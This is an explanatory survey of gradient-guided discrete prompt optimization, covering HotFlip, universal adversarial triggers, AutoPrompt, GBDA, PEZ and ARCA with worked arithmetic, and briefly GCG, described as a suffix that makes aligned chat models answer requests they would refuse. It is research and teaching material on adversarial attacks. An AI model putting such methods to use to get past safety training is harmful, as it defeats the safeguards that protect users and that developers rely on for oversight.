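# Discrete prompt optimization before greedy coordinate gradient

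## What is discrete prompt optimization, and why is it hard?

Discrete prompt optimization is the automatic search for a short sequence of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, that makes a model behave in a chosen way. The chosen behaviour can be a wrong label from a news classifier, a correct answer to a factual question, or one particular sentence of output. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, a software library of such methods, cover all of these cases with one formula:

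$$\min_{t \in T} \; \big[\, \mathcal{L}(M(a_1 t b_1), y_1) + \dots + \mathcal{L}(M(a_N t b_N), y_N) \,\big]$$

Here $t$ is the sequence under search, usually called a trigger, and $T$ is the set of permitted triggers, such as all sequences of 20 tokens. In the $i$-th input, the trigger goes between a fixed prefix $a_i$ and a fixed suffix $b_i$, either of which may be empty. The model $M$ processes the joined text, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as its output gets closer to the target $y_i$. $N$ is the number of inputs on which the same trigger has to work, which may be just one.

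The toolkit paper *promptolution* (2025) divides prompt optimization into continuous and discrete approaches. A continuous or "soft" prompt is a list of vectors that goes straight into the model in place of words. Soft prompts are easier to optimize because ordinary training methods can find good ones. But *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain et al., 2023) points out that they cannot be typed into a model that accepts only text, and that they do not carry over to a model with different internal vectors. Discrete prompts avoid both limitations because they are made of real tokens.

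People now also use "prompt optimization" for methods in which a second language model proposes rewordings of an instruction and a program keeps the best. Those methods don't need access to the model's internals. The older line of work uses gradients, which are also used to train neural networks, and often produces strings that no person would write. It starts with *HotFlip*, by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), which fools text classifiers by changing a few characters, and leads to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), which introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). These gradient-based methods are still used, and not only for attacks. For example, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) includes GCG among the baselines for recovering the roughly 30-token prompt that generated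 a dataset.

### Tokens, one-hot vectors and embeddings

A neural network computes with numbers, so text has to become numbers first. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be characters, words or pieces of words, all from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The language models discussed here often have vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, though a model that reads single characters needs only an alphabet.

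A one-hot vector records which token in the vocabulary is at a given position. It has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. If the vocabulary were *the, film, lamp, good, bad*, the vector for *film* would be (0, 1, 0, 0, 0).

The model then replaces the one-hot vector with an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. It does this by multiplying the one-hot vector by a table with one row per token, which picks out that token's row. Suppose the row for *film* is (1.0, 0.2). Real embeddings are longer. The news classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked used 25 numbers per character, and large language models use thousands per token.

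All the methods below depend in some way on writing the lookup as a multiplication, which works for any vector, including ones that don't represent a token. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, feed their model vectors of probabilities. Half *good* and half *bad* gives the midpoint of the two embeddings, and a one-hot vector is the special case in which one token has all the probability. The model can compute an output for the midpoint even though no text contains such a word. For the same reason, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) note in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, one can treat the one-hot vector as continuous and take a gradient with respect to it, which gives one slope for each vocabulary token at each position of the input.

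### Three kinds of model, three losses

A search works by lowering a single number, the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a chosen output. The loss is near 0 when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls. Different kinds of models compute the probability differently.

A classifier gives a probability to each of a few labels. For example, a sentiment classifier might give a film review probability 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative". If an attacker wants the label "negative", the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. A trigger that raises the probability of "negative" to 0.6 lowers the loss to about 0.51. An attacker who wants any wrong label can instead raise the loss on the correct one. Ebrahimi and colleagues do this, so their search maximizes a loss while most later ones minimize one, which is only a change of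 sign.

A masked language model, such as Google's BERT, fills in a blank anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. Because the model predicts words rather than labels, *AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) turns a classification task into a blank to fill. It joins the review, the trigger and a blank, then adds up the probabilities of the words that stand for each label. If the model gives the blank a probability of 0.3 for *great* and 0.2 for *wonderful*, and those two words stand for "positive", then the probability of "positive" is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

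An autoregressive language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, gives a probability to each possible next token given everything before it, and writes by adding one token at a time. The probability of a whole target phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the earlier part of the phrase. Zou and colleagues write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}),$$

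where $x_{1:n}$ is the prompt and the starred tokens are the $H$ tokens of the target. For a target of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the product is 0.08 and the loss about 2.53. Because the target is known in advance, one forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) gives all three probabilities at once.

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, show that keeping this loss below 0.69 guarantees the target if the model always writes its most probable next token. A loss that low means the whole target phrase has a probability above 0.5. Each token in it must then also have a probability above 0.5, so no other token can be more probable. A higher loss may still be low enough, since a token with probability 0.2 is chosen whenever every other token is less probable.

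### Attacks, access and aligned models

Much of this work grew out of research on adversarial examples. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, define these as inputs that an adversary designs to make a neural network behave incorrectly. Researchers on images usually also require that a person not notice the change, and they enforce this by limiting how far the pixel values move. Text has no such convenient measure. Guo and colleagues point out that inserting one token, the word *not*, can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Some methods therefore restrict which replacements are allowed, while others add a separate string of tokens and do not try to hide it.

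The methods also assume white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and therefore its gradients. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) contrasts this with black-box access, where an attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A prompt optimized on one model sometimes works on another, which is called transfer, so an attacker may not need white-box access to the target model.

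GCG, the last of the methods, targeted a new kind of model, the aligned chat model. A language model trained only on internet text follows instructions badly and reproduces the toxicity in its data. Carlini and colleagues describe how developers then train it further on tasks phrased as instructions, and on human judgments of which outputs are better, until it is "helpful and harmless". The resulting model converses and refuses requests that could cause harm. The search still uses the autoregressive loss, but the developer has trained the model specifically against the outputs that the attacker wants.

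### Why gradient descent does not apply

The gradient of the loss gives, for each input number, the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again, and repeats. This works well on images because slightly changing a pixel's brightness still produces a valid pixel.

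Suppose the trigger is one word, currently *film*, with the embedding (1.0, 0.2), and the loss on the review above is 2.30. Suppose also that the slopes of the loss along the two coordinates are 2 and −1. A gradient descent step of size 0.01 moves the embedding to (0.98, 0.21), where the loss is slightly lower, but no token has that embedding. The prompt has to be text, so the search must return to a real token. The nearest one is still *film*, so the trigger hasn't changed.

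The same problem occurs with real prompts. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that after gradient descent had moved a prompt's embeddings, each was still closest to its original token, so converting them back gave exactly the original text. Wen and colleagues write that methods that convert back after every step can also get stuck this way, making no progress if the neighbouring tokens are far away and the step size is badly tuned.

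Larger steps do reach other tokens, but the slopes are unreliable at that distance, because the gradient describes the loss only close to the current token, where there are no other tokens. Suppose *lamp* has the embedding (−0.5, 0.9). Extending the slopes at *film* to *lamp* predicts that the loss will fall by 3.7, from 2.30 to −1.40, which is impossible because the negative logarithm of a probability is never below zero.

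### The size of the search

Without gradient descent, the obvious alternative is to try prompts and keep the best. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a trigger 20 tokens long, the length that Zou and colleagues used for every method they compared, there are 32,000<sup>20</sup> possible triggers, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, which is too many for any computer to test.

A more modest approach, coordinate search, changes one token at a time while the others stay fixed, keeps the change that helps most, and then repeats. Researchers call this coordinate descent when the score should fall and coordinate ascent when it should rise. With 20 positions and 31,999 alternatives for each, there are 639,980 possible changes, and an exact comparison needs a forward pass for every one. Jones and colleagues call this much computation prohibitive even for a single position. Even at 1,000 forward passes per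 second, choosing the best single change would take almost 11 minutes, and 500 such changes would take nearly four days. A GCG run with the settings of Zou and colleagues tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, for a total of 256,000 tests, fewer than half of what the exact method needs for its first change.

Even the exact method might miss the best trigger, because two changes may help together when neither helps alone. Madsen and colleagues give the double negative as an example of an effect that a search changing one word at a time can miss. Testing every pair of changes to a 20-token trigger would take about 195 billion forward passes, so nearly all methods accept the risk of missing such pairs.

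### Two families of answer

One family of methods keeps real tokens in the prompt throughout the search and uses the gradient only to choose which replacements to test. One forward pass and one backward pass (the computation that produces the gradient) are enough to estimate the effect of every single-token replacement. These estimates rely on the first-order approximation that failed in the *lamp* example, but they can still rank replacements usefully when they are inaccurate. In the usual version, the search takes the *k* highest-ranked replacements, called the candidate set, computes their true loss and keeps the best. HotFlip introduced the ranking. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, applied it to strings meant to work on any input, and AutoPrompt, ARCA (the method of Jones and colleagues) and GCG all build on it.

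The other family lets go of real tokens for a while. It optimizes continuous numbers, where gradient descent does apply, and converts them into tokens during the search or at the end. GBDA, the method of Guo and colleagues, adjusts the probability of each token at each position. PEZ, from Wen and colleagues, adjusts a soft prompt but measures its slopes at the nearest real tokens. The weak point of this family is the conversion, because numbers that give a low loss may have no tokens near them that do the same. (There are also searches that use no gradients at all, such as random search and genetic algorithms, which Ben-Tov and Sharif treat as a separate group.)

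The seven methods had quite different purposes, and only GCG was designed for aligned chat models.

| Method | Date | Introduced by | Models attacked or prompted | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | December 2017 | Ebrahimi and colleagues | Character-level news classifier | Adversarial examples, also for training sturdier classifiers |
| Universal triggers | August 2019 | Wallace and colleagues | Text classifiers, reading-comprehension models, GPT-2 | One attack for all inputs; analysis of models |
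| AutoPrompt | October 2020 | Shin and colleagues | BERT and RoBERTa (masked language models) | Finding out what a model learned in training |
| GBDA | April 2021 | Guo and colleagues | Text classifiers built on transformers, the standard language-model design | Fluent adversarial examples |
| PEZ | February 2023 | Wen and colleagues | Text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text; language models used as classifiers | Readable prompts that carry over between models |
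| ARCA | March 2023 | Jones and colleagues | GPT-2 and GPT-J (autoregressive language models) | Auditing a model before release |
| GCG | July 2023 | Zou and colleagues | Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat (aligned chat models) | A suffix that makes a model answer requests it would refuse |

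## How did gradients come to choose which character to change?

At first, researchers used gradients to find where to edit a text and chose the edits themselves. In April 2017, eight months before HotFlip, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, attacked a classifier that reads an encyclopedia entry character by character and assigns it to one of 14 classes, such as *Company* or *Film*. For each text, they took the 50 characters with the largest gradients and looked for words and phrases where these clustered. A person then deleted one of those words, inserted an invented but plausible fact nearby, or replaced a word with a misspelling from a list of common ones. Changing *film* to *flim* in one entry moved the classifier from 99.6% confidence in *Film* to 99.0% confidence in *Company*.

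Each example took about 15 minutes and some human effort, and Liang and colleagues left automation to future work. They used the gradient entries for the letters in *flim* to confirm that the typo should raise the loss. HotFlip performs that check on every possible typo at once and picks the one expected to raise the loss most.

### A flip as a vector

Ebrahimi and colleagues represent a text as a series of one-hot vectors, one per character. Their basic operation, the flip, replaces one character with another. With an alphabet of *a*, *b* and *c*, flipping *a* to *c* changes the vector at that position from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1). The difference is (−1, 0, 1), with −1 at the old character and +1 at the new one. Every other position stays the same, so the vector $v$ for the whole flip has zeros everywhere else.

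Let $J(x)$ be the loss on the correct label for the text $x$, which the attacker wants to raise. For a small step $v$, the gradient gives the approximation

$$J(x+v) \approx J(x) + \nabla_x J(x)^\top v .$$

A flip is not a small step, but HotFlip uses the formula anyway. Since $v$ has only two entries that aren't zero, the product on the right reduces to a subtraction. For a flip from $a$ to $b$ at position $i$,

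$$\nabla_x J(x)^\top v = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} .$$

The later gradient-guided searches rely on this first-order approximation. Once the backward pass has produced the gradient, the search only has to subtract and sort. The second term is the same for all replacements at one position, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it matters when the search compares flips at different positions.

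The previous section used the same calculation to estimate the effect of replacing *film* with *lamp*. Each entry of the one-hot gradient is the dot product of a token's embedding and the slopes along the embedding's coordinates. The entry is 1.8 for *film* and −1.9 for *lamp*, and subtracting the first from the second gives the estimate of −3.7.

Liang and colleagues published enough numbers to apply the formula to their typo as well. Changing *film* to *flim* takes two flips, with estimated rises in the loss of about 0.03 and 0.05. The loss actually rose by more than 4.6, because the probability of *Film* fell from 99.6% to at most 1%. The estimate had the right sign but was too small by a factor of more than 60, because the classifier was so confident at the start that its loss was almost flat there.

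### A toy example

Suppose a classifier with two labels reads texts of two characters, again from the alphabet *a*, *b*, *c*. The current text is *ab* and the loss on its correct label is 0.40, which means that the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.67. Suppose the backward pass gives these gradient entries:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 (now *a*) | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
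| Position 2 (now *b*) | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

For each of the four possible flips, the estimate is the new character's entry minus the old character's entry in the same row. The last two columns contain true values, invented for this example, which an attacker could learn only by running the classifier on each new text.

| Flip | New text | Estimated change in loss | True loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
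| Position 1, *a* to *b* | *bb* | 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7 | 1.50 | +1.10 |
| Position 1, *a* to *c* | *cb* | −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Position 2, *b* to *a* | *aa* | 0.5 − (−0.4) = +0.9 | 0.80 | +0.40 |
| Position 2, *b* to *c* | *ac* | 0.8 − (−0.4) = +1.2 | 0.60 | +0.20 |

The estimate ranks *ac* highest, but the true loss for *ac* is only 0.60, so the correct label still has a probability of 0.55 and the attack fails. The best flip was to *bb*, which leaves the correct label with a probability of 0.22.

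The estimate fails here because it extends the slope at *ab* along the whole flip. Between *ab* and *ac* lie mixtures such as "half *b*, half *c*". The loss might climb to 0.80 at the even mixture and then fall back to 0.60 at *ac*, and the gradient at *ab* contains no information about the second half of that path. (Testing a whole candidate set, as later methods do, reduces the problem.)

### Insertions, deletions and several changes at once

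A flip doesn't change the text's length, but many typos add or drop a letter. HotFlip treats these insertions and deletions as sequences of flips. Each word has a fixed number of slots, with padding after its last letter. To turn *cat* into *chat*, the search flips *a* to *h* in the second slot, *t* to *a* in the third, and the padding to *t* in the fourth. A deletion shifts the later letters to the left. The estimate for an insertion or deletion is the sum of the estimates for its flips.

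Long chains have more terms in that sum, so their estimates aren't comparable with the estimate for a single flip. HotFlip therefore divides each estimate by the length of its vector, which is $\sqrt{2N}$ for a chain of $N$ flips because each flip contributes one −1 and one +1. For the insertion into *cat* that is $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.45. This correction may not matter much. In a follow-up paper, *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) tried two ways of normalizing and found that they had little effect.

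One change is often not enough to fool a classifier. A greedy search would make the best change, compute a new gradient and repeat. HotFlip instead uses a beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising texts at each step. It computes a gradient for each of them, scores every possible next change, and again keeps the best $b$ of all the results. The search continues for at most $r$ steps, where $r$ is the budget of changes. The score of a sequence of changes $v_1, \dots, v_k$ is the sum of their estimates, each taken from the gradient at the text as it stood just before that change:

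$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x J(x_{j-1})^\top v_j .$$

Here $x_0$ is the original text and $x_j$ is the text after $j$ changes.

This takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and $br$ backward passes. Computing the exact loss of every change would take on the order of $brL|V|$ forward passes, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ is the size of the alphabet. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam of 10 and a budget of 20 changes, the gradient method takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while the exact search takes about 2.8 million forward passes.

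A beam also gives some protection against bad estimates. In the toy example, a beam of two would keep *aa* as well as *ac*, and the next forward pass would show that *aa* already fools the classifier. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) measured the benefit in *White-to-Black*, using a classifier that detects toxic comments. To change the label, HotFlip needed an average of 13.8 flips with a beam of one, 4.6 with a beam of five and 4.5 with a beam of ten. Nearly all of the difference came from a hard minority of comments, mostly ones full of repeated profanities. On the other 85%, HotFlip needed 2.24 flips with a beam of one and 2.16 with a beam of ten.

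The scoring rule adds up only estimates. If the first estimate is far too high, the error stays in the total for the rest of the search, even though the next forward pass computes the true loss. In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues instead ranked each sequence by its true loss so far plus the estimate for the next change, which worked better.

### How good is the estimate?

To test the estimates in the same study, Ebrahimi and colleagues took a model that translates German into English, made the flip with the highest estimate in every word of each test sentence, and measured how much the loss rose. The true rises varied more than the estimated ones, but the rank correlation between them was 0.61 (1 would mean identical rankings). They concluded that the estimate is good enough for ranking changes. This evidence is indirect because they compared whole sentences with one flip per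 word, while the search has to rank alternative flips within one text. Longer sentences also have more flips contributing to both the estimated and true rises, which may account for some of the correlation.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested the estimate more directly, with less favorable results. It searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, sampling replacements from the 1,024 tokens that the estimate ranked highest. Within that list, a better rank hardly made a token more likely to help, although the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. When *ADAPT* sampled from the whole vocabulary instead, tokens with better ranks helped more often. The estimate can therefore narrow a large vocabulary to a promising part, but it is a poor guide to the best token within that part.

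How well random changes work compared with gradient-chosen ones depends on the attacker's goal. When Ebrahimi and colleagues only wanted to spoil a translation, deleting random letters did almost as much damage as deleting letters chosen with the gradient. Random flips did worse, since there are many more flips than deletions to choose from. Random changes also did much worse when the aim was to remove one particular word from the translation and leave the rest alone. For French sentences, successful attacks of this kind changed 1.9 characters on average with the gradient and 7.7 without it.

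Researchers still use the method to probe models. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, replaced tokens in encyclopedia text and found that HotFlip-style replacements raised the loss more than random ones at the same positions in all six GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models they tested. Their version also computes the true loss for the 50 top-ranked tokens, so the larger increase isn't due to the gradient alone.

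### The attack on a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, which contains news items in four classes (World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology). The classifier, trained on 120,000 items and tested on 7,600, builds a vector for each word from its characters and then processes the sequence of words. The attack used a beam size of 10 and could change at most 10% of the characters in a text. It could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, since that would be more likely to change the meaning.

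The attack succeeded on more than 90% of the texts even when the classifier had to be at least 90% confident in the wrong label. With a threshold of 50%, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a text of 200. About 80% of the changes were flips, and among the rest, deletions were twice as common as insertions. Greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence, and an attacker who tried random characters without access to the gradient did much worse. In one item about the Soweto township, replacing the last letter of *mood* with a capital *P* changed the label from World, at 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, at 95%.

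People mostly still understood the texts after HotFlip altered them. At least three crowd workers labelled each of 600 items, half of which had been altered so that the classifier got them wrong. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones.

The classifier is much more sensitive to character changes than human readers are, and the vectors it builds for misspelled words suggest why. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that after one flip turns *local* into *loral*, the nearest words are *moral* and *coral*, and *local* isn't among the closest four. A word-level classifier would treat *loral* as an unknown word, but a character-level classifier builds a vector for any string, so the vector for a typo can be close to that of an unrelated word.

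But models that don't read single characters are vulnerable to typos too. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) attacked BERT, which reads pieces of words. HotFlip's character gradients don't apply there, because changing a letter can change how the tokenizer splits the word. The paper's attack instead tries changes and measures the loss, without using gradients. It fooled BERT on 98.51% of the AG's News texts, with 3.68 character edits on average. HotFlip therefore contributed an efficient way to find such edits in one kind of model, but the weakness is much more widespread.

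### Training against the attack

Speed mattered to Ebrahimi and colleagues partly because they wanted to use the attack to defend models through adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Attacks that take minutes per example are far too slow for this, and even HotFlip's beam search was too slow. They instead computed one gradient per text and made all the top-ranked flips at once, changing 20% of the characters. They left out insertions and deletions, which take longer to generate, and tested the resulting model only against flips.

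They compared this with two other ways of making training examples. One makes random character changes and needs no gradient. The other, adapted from work by Miyato and colleagues, adds noise to the character embeddings in a direction that raises the loss, so its examples don't correspond to any real text.

| Training | Errors on clean texts | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
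| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip's flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real flips worked best on both measures, and it even made the classifier slightly more accurate on clean texts. But attacks still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call beyond an acceptable rate. They attribute this mainly to the mismatch between the quick attack used in training and the stronger beam search used at test time.

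The translation study made the shortcut faster by choosing the best change for each word separately, so adversarial training took only about three times as long as ordinary training. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. On French, their attack cut the ordinary model's score from 37.54 to 5.36. The adversarially trained model scored 31.94 under attack and 37.15 on clean text. However, this test used the same fast attack as training, and heavy random noise still cut the adversarially trained model's score to 7.78.

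Proving that a classifier resists character edits is even harder. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained classifiers for which they could prove, for some texts, that no small set of character edits changes the label. On AG's News, the proof covered 38.80% of test texts for one edit and 13.93% for two. HotFlip typically made several edits.

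### From characters to words

The derivation also applies to tokens other than characters. If the one-hot vectors represent words, the same subtraction estimates the effect of replacing a word. But changing *good* to *bad* in a film review changes what the review means, so a classifier that changes its label is correct.

Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore added constraints when they attacked a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The embeddings of the old and new words had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 (the measure is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction). Both words had to be the same part of speech. The search could not replace very common words such as *the*, or swap one form of a word for another.

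Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changed words, 2% of the test reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. Some replaced a positive word with an even more positive one, such as *good* with *terrific*, in a clearly negative review. The constraints rule out most words at each position, and the few left have embeddings similar to the original's, so the classifier's input hardly changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples pose less of a threat to models that take words as input. This holds for an attacker who must preserve the text's meaning, but it does not show that the gradient is useless for choosing words. The methods that came next mostly dropped the requirement to preserve meaning.

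### A new search for every text

HotFlip starts from scratch on each input, so fooling a classifier on a thousand texts doesn't reduce the computation needed for the next one. Gil and colleagues named this as one of its main drawbacks, along with the number of passes that a beam search needs for each text.

To remedy this, Gil and colleagues trained a second neural network to imitate HotFlip. They ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments and recorded each flip. The network learned to predict from the text alone, without the classifier's gradients, which position to change and which character to put there. It then attacked new comments 19 to 39 times faster than HotFlip with a beam of five or ten. The best version needed 5.05 flips on average, compared with 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam of ten. Gil and colleagues also used the network to attack Perspective, a Google service that scores toxicity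 and whose model is not public. Of the 136 toxic comments they tried, 42% lost their "toxic" label.

The network could not have done this if each text's weaknesses were unrelated to those of other texts. Some of what HotFlip found on one comment must also have applied to others, but HotFlip did not reuse it for the next one.

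## How could one short string mislead a model on every input?

Wallace and colleagues searched directly for weaknesses that many inputs share. Each of their universal triggers is a string that has to work on every input of a given kind, such as every film review. Someone with white-box access to the model can find a trigger and pass it to others, who can use it without that access. Because a trigger can't depend on the details of a particular text, one that works probably exploits something general that the model has learned. Wallace and colleagues therefore used triggers to analyze models as well as to attack them.

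Unlike HotFlip's edits, a trigger is added before or after the original text and leaves it unchanged. A person can still read the whole review, and its correct label should stay the same as long as the added words don't express an opinion.

### One loss for many inputs

Where HotFlip raises the loss on a single text, the search for a universal trigger lowers an average:

$$\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t; x))\big]$$

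Here $x$ is an input drawn from the dataset $D$, $t; x$ is the trigger followed by that input, $f$ is the model and $\tilde{y}$ is the output the attacker wants. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the expected value, here the average loss over all inputs. Computing this average exactly at every step would be slow, so the search estimates it from a small sample of the inputs, called a batch.

The trigger starts as a placeholder, such as *the the the*. One forward and one backward pass over the batch give the average gradient of the loss at each trigger position. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the current token at position $i$, the estimated effect of replacing it with a token whose embedding is $e'$ is

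$$(e' - e_i)^\top \nabla_{e_i} \mathcal{L} .$$

This is HotFlip's first-order approximation, written with embeddings instead of one-hot vectors. The token with the lowest value now ranks first because the aim is to reduce the loss. Ranking the whole vocabulary takes one dot product per token, and for every model in the study this took less computation than a forward pass.

Suppose the trigger is one word, the batch has three positive reviews, and the attacker wants the model to label them "negative". To keep the arithmetic simple, let the current word have the embedding (0, 0). The candidates are *film*, with the embedding (1.0, 0.2), and *lamp*, with (−0.5, 0.9).

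| | Slopes of the loss | Estimate for *film* | Estimate for *lamp* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | (−2, 0) | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Review 2 | (1, −2) | +0.6 | −2.3 |
| Review 3 | (1, −1) | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Average | (0, −1) | −0.2 | −0.9 |

A search on the first review alone would choose *film*, which would probably make the attack less effective on the other two. Averaging over all three reviews gives *lamp* instead. Averaging the slopes and then taking one dot product per word gives the same number as averaging the three estimates, so ranking the vocabulary takes no more computation for 300 reviews than for three, although the passes through the model do. Ben-Tov and Sharif still use this scheme in 2026, drawing a new small batch at each step.

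### Testing the best candidates

The search then works from left to right with a beam, computing the true loss on the batch for the *k* highest-ranked tokens at each position. For reading comprehension, it uses 20 candidates and a beam of five, so each position after the first produces 100 triggers to test. The five with the lowest loss are kept for the next position. Unlike in HotFlip's beam search, a bad estimate matters only if it keeps a good token out of the candidate set.

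Wallace and colleagues acknowledge an earlier version of this check. *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (He and Glass, 2018) looked for inputs that would make a dialogue model likely to give a chosen rude reply. The search went through the input one position at a time, using the gradient to pick 100 candidate words for each position and then testing each word exactly. But it looked for one input per reply, not a string that works in front of many inputs.

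Testing more candidates with the exact check greatly improved the sentiment triggers, even with a beam of one. A wider beam hardly helped against classifiers but helped substantially in reading comprehension. Wallace and colleagues also tried taking small gradient steps and projecting to the nearest token, but this converged more slowly.

### Film reviews and sentence pairs

The first target was a recurrent neural network that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with 86.4% accuracy. The search excluded a list of sentiment words, since adding *terrible* to a review would prove little. Three added words cut the accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and a different three cut the accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer strings lowered accuracy more. On positive reviews, it was 46% with one added word and 13% with ten.

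The next experiment used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. These labels are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. The attack put a single word in front of the hypothesis. With the word *nobody*, the accuracy of one model, ESIM, on entailment pairs fell from 89.49% to 0.03%. Another model, DA, labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. The attack was much less effective on pairs that really were contradictions, where the five best words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

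The entailment experiment mostly shows how fragile the SNLI models were, because a search without the gradient also worked. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, drew 256 random strings of three words and kept the most damaging one. It cut ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.36%, leaving almost no room for the gradient to improve the attack. On positive film reviews, the best random string left accuracy at 49.17%, while the search of Wallace and colleagues cut it to 18.92%. The sentiment experiment is therefore better evidence for the search method.

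### Why one word was enough

The fragility comes from how people wrote the dataset. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes how crowd workers saw a premise, usually a photo caption, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Many took shortcuts, such as contradicting a caption by writing that nobody was there or that the people in it were sleeping. Cats appear often in the contradictions, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

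Words like these predict the label. A simple classifier without access to the premise labelled 67% of the test pairs correctly, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34%. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts. ESIM seems to have relied on them too, since it scored 92.6% on the pairs that the simple classifier got right and 71.3% on the others.

To find out whether triggers exploit the artifacts, Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in the hypotheses by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

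$$\text{PMI}(\textit{word}, \textit{label}) = \log \frac{p(\textit{word}, \textit{label})}{p(\textit{word})\, p(\textit{label})}$$

PMI is zero when a word and a label occur together as often as expected by chance, and high when they occur together much more often. Of all words, *nobody* had the highest PMI with "contradiction". Of 30 trigger words, ten for each target label, 23 were in the top 5% by PMI with their label.

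This overlap could be a coincidence, so the reverse test is more convincing. Wallace and colleagues took words with a very high PMI for "contradiction" and used them as triggers without any search. *No*, *tv* and *naked* each cut DA's accuracy on entailment pairs to below 4%. Reversing the sentence's meaning could explain the drop for *no*, but not for *tv*.

In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) add evidence from an attack that uses no data. They optimized nonsense inputs until the model confidently assigned them a label, then searched for triggers on those inputs as if they were real examples. The triggers worked about as well as ones found with real data. On SNLI, they worked equally well when the nonsense inputs had no premise, as one would expect if the model had learned to associate labels with words in the hypothesis.

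The artifacts don't explain everything. *Conspicuous*, one of the trigger words for "entailment", was only at the 22nd percentile for that label. The artifacts also don't make it obvious why contradictions were so hard to flip. Wallace and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't share words with every premise.

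*Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) gives clearer evidence that word counts leave much of a trigger's effect unexplained, at least in one model. The target was a BERT model that finds unfair clauses in terms of service. An eight-token trigger optimized with gradients cut its accuracy on unfair clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%. The eight words most typical of fair clauses, chosen by a variant of PMI that favors common words, cut it only to about 60%.

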